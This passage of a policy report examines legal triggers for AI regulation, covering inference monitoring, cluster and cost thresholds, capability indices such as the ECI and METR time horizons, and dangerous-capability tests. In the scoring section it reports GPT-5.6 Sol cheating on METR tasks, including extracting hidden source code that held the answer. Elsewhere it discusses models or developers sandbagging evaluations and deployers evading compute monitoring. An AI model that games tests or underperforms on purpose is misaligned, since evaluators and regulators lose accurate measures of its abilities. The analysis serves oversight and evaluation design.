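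But training compute is far larger than the compute used for any single task. The smaller model in the table would have to produce 30 million long answers before its inference matched its training compute. Someone who wanted help with one cyberattack would use far less. The larger model would match its training compute in 45 days simply by being popular enough to give a billion short answers a day. A regulator could apply a much lower threshold to each customer, but it would then receive reports about many ordinary businesses that use AI heavily.

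Caputo cautions that this monitoring would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. He also cautions that it might fail technically if dangerous uses don't take unusual amounts of compute. He still expects some broader form of compute governance to be necessary, because using a lot of compute is a fairly reliable way to improve capabilities across many fields.

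The EU would probably need new legal language for this. Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch those words quite far to cover newer sources of capability such as reasoning.

### What providers can record about inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor inference, verify reports about it or restrict it. The evidence comes mainly from the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty as deployable now, two as feasible in two to three years, two as needing perhaps five to ten years of research and one as speculative. A second rater scored seven of the twenty, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

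The mechanisms most relevant to counting compute have very different ratings:

| Mechanism | What it would give a regulator | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token records for each request | Number of tokens read and written | Deployable |
| Separate records of reasoning and cached tokens | How much the model reasoned, and how much work the provider reused | Deployable |
| Account identity and request logs | Which customer made the request | Deployable |
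| Records of which expert components a model used | A rough idea of the kind of task | Near-term |
| Attestation from a secure enclave | Evidence that a particular model ran in a protected environment | Near-term |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | A link between the input, the model and the output | Needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Mathematical proof of the computation without revealing the model or input | Needs research |
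| Energy use for each request | A physical check on computation | Speculative |

Companies keep token records because they charge by the token. To convert token counts into FLOP, a regulator would need the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which providers know but often keep secret.

A "deployable" rating means only that a major provider already uses the basic technology, not that a regulator can trust the result. Companies report their own token records, and billing makes those records more credible because customers would complain about inflated totals. That check is missing when a company runs a model for its own staff, since no customer receives a bill. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that how to apply its duties to inference is still undeveloped.

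Attestation would give the regulator better evidence. With attestation, the model runs in an enclave, a part of the hardware that isolates the computation and produces a cryptographic statement about the code it runs. An outsider can check this statement without trusting the company's own report. Google's cloud service offers enclaves, and Nvidia supports confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips, but Ansari found no provider that offered attestation to people who use its models. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less about the model and the user, but producing them for a frontier model would take far too much extra time and computation to be commercially viable.

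### Cooperative and hostile deployers

Ansari also tests the mechanisms against four kinds of adversary (developers, deployers who run models for others, users, and people who fine-tune models), each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against the most capable users.

No measure is adequate against a state-level deployer. Seventeen are inadequate, and only enclave attestation, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions and limits on usage keep some of their value. Such a deployer owns the machines, so it can turn off the filters and falsify or stop the token records. It might also steal the keys that make the signatures trustworthy.

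These results matter for a legal threshold because the organisations it most needs to cover might also have the strongest reasons to underreport. Metering could still work well for large companies that want to keep their customers and stay on good terms with regulators, since inspectors could compare token records with bills. But metering would be a poor basis for an agreement between governments that don't trust each other.

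Locally run models are even harder to monitor, because Ansari's ratings apply to commercial providers, and a person who runs an open model on a private machine has no provider to keep records. Long reasoning doesn't necessarily require a large cluster. The smaller model's million-token answer takes 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 working at only 1% of its peak speed would finish in under three hours. Groups of independent machines can also share the work of running one model, with each handling only part of a request.

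Ord argues that if a model needs a lot of inference to be useful, people who download it have to pay for that inference themselves, which makes open models less attractive and less dangerous. Like chip scarcity, though, this cost does little to stop someone who has only a few tasks to run.

Monitoring inference also affects many more people than monitoring training. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would permit enough monitoring for effective enforcement. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by collecting only monthly token totals for each customer. But those totals wouldn't distinguish a drug company's research from an attempt to design a weapon, so the regulator would have to ask for more detail whenever a total looked suspicious.

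Jurisdiction also makes inference difficult to regulate. A user in one country can send a request to a company in a second, which runs the model in a third on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth. But few countries host large training runs, while people use models almost everywhere, so inference may be the only stage that many governments can effectively regulate.

### Thresholds for whole clusters

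A regulator can avoid separating training from inference by measuring the capacity of hardware that could do either. A capacity threshold uses only two quantities from the hardware method for estimating training compute, the number of chips and their peak speed.

The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 had such a threshold alongside its better-known one for models. According to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware, companies that rented out computing infrastructure had to report clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. That capacity equals about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and the order's model threshold of 10^26 in 29 days.

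The networking condition focused the rule on clusters suited to conventional training. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make that condition less useful. A capacity rule also can't show what a cluster is used for, since the same chips might train a frontier model, answer millions of customers' questions or run climate simulations.

For that reason, a capacity threshold works better with checks on customers. The executive order required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Proposals for wider "know your customer" rules, modelled on those for banks, would have providers ask who owns and runs the customer's business and how it plans to use the compute. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's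 data or code. At 40% utilisation, a warning at one-quarter of the 10^25 threshold would come after about 1.75 million H100-hours.

Compute structuring, in which a customer splits work among cloud companies, would defeat such warnings unless the companies shared their totals. Inference is also harder to check than training, because a training customer typically reserves many chips for weeks, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many sent automatically by other companies' software.

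### The US remote-access rule

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued a rule that uses capacity to decide when a sale of chips needs a licence. The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from legally buying the most advanced AI chips but let them rent those chips in data centres outside China, especially in Southeast Asia.

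According to the National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, even if the links are only digital.

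TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 runs at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit operations, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. ChinaTalk rounds the limit to about 760 H100s.

A cluster of that size could perform the following amount of training in 90 days at 40% utilisation:

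760 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

It would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in four days and Ord's example of 10^24 in 39 days. It would take about 385 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Few developers would want to spend that long on one run, since better methods and chips would appear in the meantime.

Lower-precision arithmetic changes this result. If a chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, its TPP stays the same because the doubled speed cancels the halved bit length. But it performs twice as many operations in the same time, and the European Commission counts every operation equally. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months.

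The remote-access limit is far lower than the executive order's. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and later rescinded, set a limit between the two on how much computing power each customer could buy a year without a licence.

| Rule | Capacity limit | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | 101,000 | 3 days |
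| AI Diffusion Rule, annual allowance | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 172 days |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP | 760 | 385 days |

The remote-access limit suits a rule meant to keep large amounts of compute from customers the US government doesn't want to have it. If it triggered model safety duties worldwide, it would cover many organisations that never train a large model. It does cover inference, as ChinaTalk points out, because it applies to any large use of the chips. At 10% utilisation, 760 H100s could produce about 65,000 of the smaller model's million-token answers a day.

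Exporters have to do much of the checking. To show that it doesn't know of prohibited access, an exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of such access, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. This gives data centres a strong reason to answer, although a dishonest customer can still hide behind an intermediary. Someone could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies, and the exporters might not realise that the sites were serving one project.

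The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts compute that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. BIS would have to verify that the chips do nothing else, which it can't do from a capacity figure. This exemption could cover a lot of compute. DayOne runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. It gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.

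ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for frontier training. The legal limit is less than 0.1% of that, so on paper it could cover nearly all of this compute. How much the limit stops will depend on licensing decisions, leaks through intermediaries and whether the US Commerce Department enforces it, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

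### Thresholds in money

A cost threshold replaces FLOP with the money a developer spends on training. Auditors already know how to examine invoices, and the amount spent gives a rough idea of whether a developer can afford to comply. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act used both measures, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs.

The cost of a training run depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12.5 million at Heim's price of $1.80 per chip-hour and about $7 million at $1. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million at the higher price and $77 million at the lower one. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would cover a developer that paid the higher price for this larger run, but not one that paid the lower price for the same computation.

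If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, a run that costs $7 million today will cost about $3.8 million in two years and $1.6 million in five. A fixed threshold of $7 million would allow 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 4.5 × 10^25 after five, so the compute threshold would in effect rise without any action by the regulator.

This helps if the aim is to cover only the most expensive models, since the leading developers' budgets have grown too, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to find every model with a particular dangerous ability. Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI researchers estimated for text prediction, and chips get cheaper at the rate above, then a performance level that costs $7 million today would cost about $480,000 in two years. Better methods make both fixed FLOP thresholds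 and fixed money thresholds miss more models over time, and cheaper chips make money thresholds miss even more.

Which costs should count is also open to dispute. A company that owns its chips might report electricity and a share of the purchase price, while a competitor that rents chips for an identical training run might report a much larger bill. A start-up might get a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it. A law could remove these differences by valuing every chip-hour at a standard market price, but the threshold would then be little more than a FLOP count multiplied by a price the regulator has to keep updating.

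The cost of the final training run is the easiest to assign to a particular model, but it leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, data and researchers' salaries, all of which can be essential to the result. It also leaves out what someone else spent on a teacher model, so a capable model made by distillation can look cheap. A broader definition would be closer to what the developer spent, but experiments and salaries often contribute to several models. The regulator would have to decide how to divide those costs between models, or use the company's total research spending instead.

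## General capability scores as triggers

A capability score describes what a finished model can do, while compute, hardware capacity and cost describe what its developer put into it. A tester runs the model on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and combines the results into one number. A small model that performs as well as a large one gets the same score, whether its developer used better data, distillation or reinforcement learning.

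A general capability score fits the EU's legal test for systemic risk well, because that test compares a model with the most advanced ones. With a reliable score, a regulator could pick a model at the edge of that group and compare every new model with it. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out a method for doing this.

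### From benchmark results to one number

The regulator starts by choosing a basket of benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six: MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; GPQA Diamond; the hardest level of MATH; HumanEval, a set of short programming problems; part of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software; and part of MLE-bench, which tests whether it can build machine-learning systems. Each benchmark should be widely accepted and measure something the others don't, since a basket of mathematics tests would measure only mathematical ability.

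The regulator then runs many models on every benchmark and puts the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues did this for 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks.

A ten-point lead means more on a benchmark where most models score about the same than on one where scores vary widely. To make the columns comparable, the regulator subtracts the column's mean, m, from each result, x, and divides by a measure of the column's spread, s:

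z = (x − m) / s

If the models average 50% on a benchmark and the spread is 20 points, a result of 70% becomes 1.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these standardised columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this component is close to an average of them all, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. In their example it accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The remaining 31%, which includes cases where a model is good at programming but poor at science, doesn't affect the score.

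A model's score is the sum of p × (x − m) / s over all the benchmarks, where p is the weight that the analysis gives a standardised column. Since p, m and s are fixed once the table is complete, the regulator can calculate one weight for each benchmark, p / s, and combine the remaining terms into a constant. In the example, the weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval, and the constant is −5.25.

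The constant sets the average of the 33 models to zero. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because its results varied least. After adjusting for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each.

### Scoring Llama 3.1 405B by hand

Hobbhahn and colleagues use the score of a reference model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the legal threshold. The table below shows the results of their formula for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as fractions.

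| Benchmark | Weight | Llama 3.1 405B result | Llama's points | GPT-4o result | GPT-4o's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.732 | 1.903 | 0.735 | 1.911 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.359 | 1.174 | 0.439 | 1.436 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.452 | 1.040 | 0.476 | 1.095 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.829 | 1.641 | 0.902 | 1.786 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.51 | | 0.98 |

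Llama scores well below GPT-4o, mostly because of its GPQA Diamond result. This score would therefore put it outside the class, although Meta trained it with nearly four times the compute that creates the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

With unrounded weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues get 0.52 for Llama and 0.99 for GPT-4o. Rounding the weights changes the scores only slightly, but a regulator that set the threshold at 0.99 and published only the rounded weights would exclude GPT-4o, its own reference model.

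The choice of reference model matters far more. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two reach 2.79, the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice to the regulator because it depends on law and policy as well as measurement.

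They also tested the ranking's stability by adding random errors to the results and removing benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Removing any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. At 0.91, about 23 of the 528 pairs of models change order, so the overall ranking is fairly stable. But a legal threshold depends only on which side of a line each model falls, so small changes near that line matter. For example, Mistral Large scored 0.94, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have taken it past GPT-4o.

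Because the benchmarks count almost equally, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, a plain average, which gives GPT-4o 63.8% and Llama 59.3%. A company or a court could understand this more easily, and it would probably classify most models the same way.

### Testing in stages

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose stopping early when a model is clearly too weak. Under their illustrative thresholds, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45% respectively. Only models that pass this stage take the remaining benchmarks and receive a combined score.

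Of the 33 models in the proposal's table, 19 would not be tested beyond MMLU-Pro. The next stage needs clearer wording, because the proposal doesn't specify whether a model has to fail both GPQA Diamond and MATH to be excluded. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, misses the minimum on GPQA Diamond but just reaches the one on MATH.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The regulator can then use a smaller set of tasks, such as 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, but the result is less precise. For a model that solves half the problems, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 problems and about 4 with 500. Tests that challenge the newest models can cost far more than $1,000, as the FrontierMath Erdős run did.

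### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Hobbhahn and colleagues' method works best when every model has been tested on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, can compare models tested on different ones. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The index is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the approach.

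The index assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected result on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. In September 2026, it gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 167.

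Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The two AI models that set the scale have no interval, so the other models' intervals only describe their position relative to those two. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, so a new model that its developer has tested on only two or three benchmarks has no ECI.

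When Epoch AI adds results and recalculates its index, an older model's score can change even though the model hasn't. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold because someone tested a competitor's model. A regulator could prevent this by using a fixed edition of the index for a set period, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues keep their weights the same between updates.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ because the distances between scores depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. The step from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability as the step from 140 to 150. This is a serious objection to extrapolating the trend, but it matters less for a trigger, which only needs to rank models correctly around a threshold.

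A harder problem is that there may be no single ranking of models by general capability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A model with an ordinary overall score could still be exceptional at one dangerous skill, and a regulator would need tests for that specific hazard to find it.

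### METR's time horizon

An ECI of 150 means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in hours instead. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

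To calculate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has the model attempt each one, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty.

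A long horizon doesn't make a model reliable. With b = 0.7, chosen here for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 83 minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a law would have to specify which horizon it uses.

Estimates for the newest models are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, which is about 15 months of progress at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. The interval was this wide because METR didn't have enough tasks that were too hard for the model. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more,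 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

The curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold of 20 minutes would have been a poor choice, because a small improvement could carry a model across it.

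METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

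Success on METR's tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like these to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate performance on real research. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's tasks, agents and way of judging success all differ from METR's. Still, a regulator that wants to know when AI can do a researcher's job would be unwise to rely on the horizon alone.

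| Score | What it measures | Uncertainty | Recent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues' score | Results on a fixed basket, relative to 33 models | Models near the threshold can change sides when results or benchmarks change | GPT-4o, 0.99; o3-mini, 3.11, the highest in early 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability across 41 benchmarks | 90% interval for each model except the two that set the scale | GPT-6 Astra, 167 in September 2026 |
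| METR's 50% time horizon | Length of mainly software tasks completed half the time | 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |

Of the general capability scores, the ECI is the most practical for ranking general models, because it covers many subjects and can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy. The time horizon is easier to explain but covers a narrower range of work. METR didn't design its evaluations as legal tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

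### Measuring generality with ADeLe

A model can also get a high average by being very good at a few things. This matters for the EU's lower class, general-purpose models, because breadth is part of the definition. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study from the same group of experts, rejects simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. For example, a score of 60% is less impressive on an exam with four options per question than on one with ten.

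Burden and colleagues instead recommend ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, which rates individual questions. They concentrate on four areas:

- attention and search
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 questions, and a language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each one demands in each area. Human reviewers have checked this method. A tested model's ability in an area is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When testing one area at a given level, ADeLe leaves out questions that demand more in another area, so that a model doesn't fail a reasoning question because the text was too hard to understand.

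The regulator still has to combine the scores for the four abilities. A model that scores 4 in three areas and 1 in the other has an ordinary average of 3.25. Its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 4 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1), or about 2.3. The model therefore exceeds a threshold of 3 only if the regulator uses the ordinary average. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe either method or a threshold.

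The aim is for ADeLe's levels to correspond to human performance, so that, for instance, one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 could answer one at level 5. Researchers can't realistically test enough people to confirm the level 5 figure. ADeLe therefore seems better suited to deciding whether a model is broadly competent than to ranking models far above most people.

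### When benchmarks stop working

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. The formula behind the ECI predicts that a model with an ECI of 167 would score about 99% on ARC-AGI, and that ten more ECI points would add less than one percentage point. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same ten points would raise the predicted score from 85% to 93%. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, for a fixed number of questions, varying their difficulty lets a benchmark cover a wider range of ability but makes its results noisier.

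Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were nearly saturated. In their early results, o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5, and these older benchmarks have since lost most of their value for distinguishing leading models. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a combined score of only 4.90. The combined scores of two models that averaged 95% and 97% would differ by about 0.2, even if the higher-scoring model were far more capable at other tasks.

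Errors in a benchmark can put the real maximum score well below 100%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a score above 84% could partly reflect memorisation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let regulators lower the maximum when a benchmark contains errors, but that doesn't help if regulators can't tell which models have memorised the answers.

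### How one model gets several scores

Even a sound benchmark can give very different results for the same model, depending on the software used to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported a score of 62.7% with its standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The standard result is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same software. The higher result may better reflect what customers can achieve with the product. If a law set a threshold of 80% without naming the software, the regulator could cite the higher score to show that the model exceeded it, and OpenAI could cite the lower score to show that it did not, and both scores would be valid.

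The scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task prohibited. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
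| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as failures follows the rules of the test, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different horizons even with the same scoring rule.

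The inference budget can affect the result just as much. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33, with a score of −2.66, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 50% on MMLU-Pro and would have left the staged tests at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the testers gave R1 too few tokens, so the result doesn't suggest that it was a weak model. Someone who wanted to keep a reasoning model below a threshold could deliberately set the token limit too low.

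### Making a score usable in law

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions and, if possible, the test software. For question-and-answer benchmarks, their protocol has the model reason step by step without worked examples, and averages three runs for most of them. For software tasks, the model gets tools to run commands and edit code. But the protocol doesn't set a token limit, the one setting that would have prevented the mistake with R1. A law would need to limit tokens or spending, and perhaps require results at both an ordinary and a high budget, since some models improve much more than others with extra inference. It would also need to specify how to score cheating.

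A developer could still make its model look weaker, either by training it to do badly on the benchmarks or by testing it with poor tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would hurt the company's reputation with customers. That is probably true of a company selling its best model, but not of one that keeps a model for its own use. The regulator could guard against this more reliably by repeating the tests and using its own result if the same methods produce a substantially higher score. A model may also underperform on purpose, so METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this, as *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes.

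Hidden questions make it harder to train a model for the test. The regulator could keep these questions on its own server and compare a model's results on them with its results on the public questions. If the model did much better on the public questions, it might have memorised them, and if it did much worse, its developer might have trained it to fail them. But companies couldn't run the whole test themselves, so a small evaluation office would have more work.

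A capability score cannot be measured until there is a model to test. A developer can forecast the score or test unfinished versions, but post-training and better tools may still raise the score substantially. For duties that have to begin during training, a regulator would still need an early indicator like planned compute. Scores are more useful after training, when regulators can use them to find capable models that took little compute to train and to check a provider's claim that a model above the compute threshold is not among the most advanced.

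The basket also needs regular renewal, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. New benchmarks keep appearing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test that covers work such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model initially scored 12%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a benchmark this hard may not separate the models below the leader, because many of them could score close to zero. A regulator would have to keep some easier benchmarks alongside it, and run the reference model on every new one to recalculate the threshold.

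## Tests for dangerous capabilities as triggers

Two models with similar general scores can differ a lot in a specific dangerous capability. On an index Anthropic calculates from many tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Yet Anthropic (2026) estimated that Sonnet's ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons was well below Opus's, and released Sonnet with fewer restrictions on biology research.

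A regulator could attach legal duties to dangerous capabilities themselves. A model's result on a test in a field such as cyber attack or biological weapons would trigger those duties, regardless of the model's training compute or average score.

### From a threat to a legal duty

A trigger of this kind needs a threat model, a set of tasks, a way to bring out the model's full ability, a pass mark and a legal consequence. A mistake in any of these can make the trigger unreliable.

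A threat model describes who might cause harm and what help they would need from AI. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. The two thresholds need different tests, because an expert team gains little from advice that would be valuable to a beginner.

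The task set makes the threat measurable. Testers cannot ethically ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so they use substitutes, which can mislead. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predict the properties of RNA sequences. On part of it, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than the much stronger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and had trouble with long, open-ended research tasks. A trigger based on the prediction task alone would have ranked the three models in the wrong order. Cyber tests can be more realistic, because a tester can run real software on an isolated machine and see whether the model breaks into it.

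Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do, including the choice of tools, prompts and inference budget. A low token limit can hide an ability, as AISI's hacking exercises showed. Refusals can also hide abilities, so a tester who wants to know what a criminal could do with a stolen or modified model has to switch off the safeguards or find a way around them.

The pass mark is difficult to set because laws and company policies describe harm in words, while tests produce percentages. An uplift study, which compares the results of people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without, comes closest to measuring what CB-1 describes. Suppose 14 of 40 beginners succeed at a harmless laboratory task with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval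 runs from about −4 to 34, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference. Even with a larger study, someone would have to decide whether 15 points counts as "significant" help.

Failure is also weaker evidence than success. A model that completes a dangerous task once has shown that it can. If it fails 20 independent attempts, its true chance of success, p, could still be as high as 14%, because

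(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05.

At that rate, an attacker would need about seven attempts on average. A law therefore has to specify whether duties begin when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability or when the developer can no longer rule it out. The second rule takes effect earlier but covers more models that are harmless.

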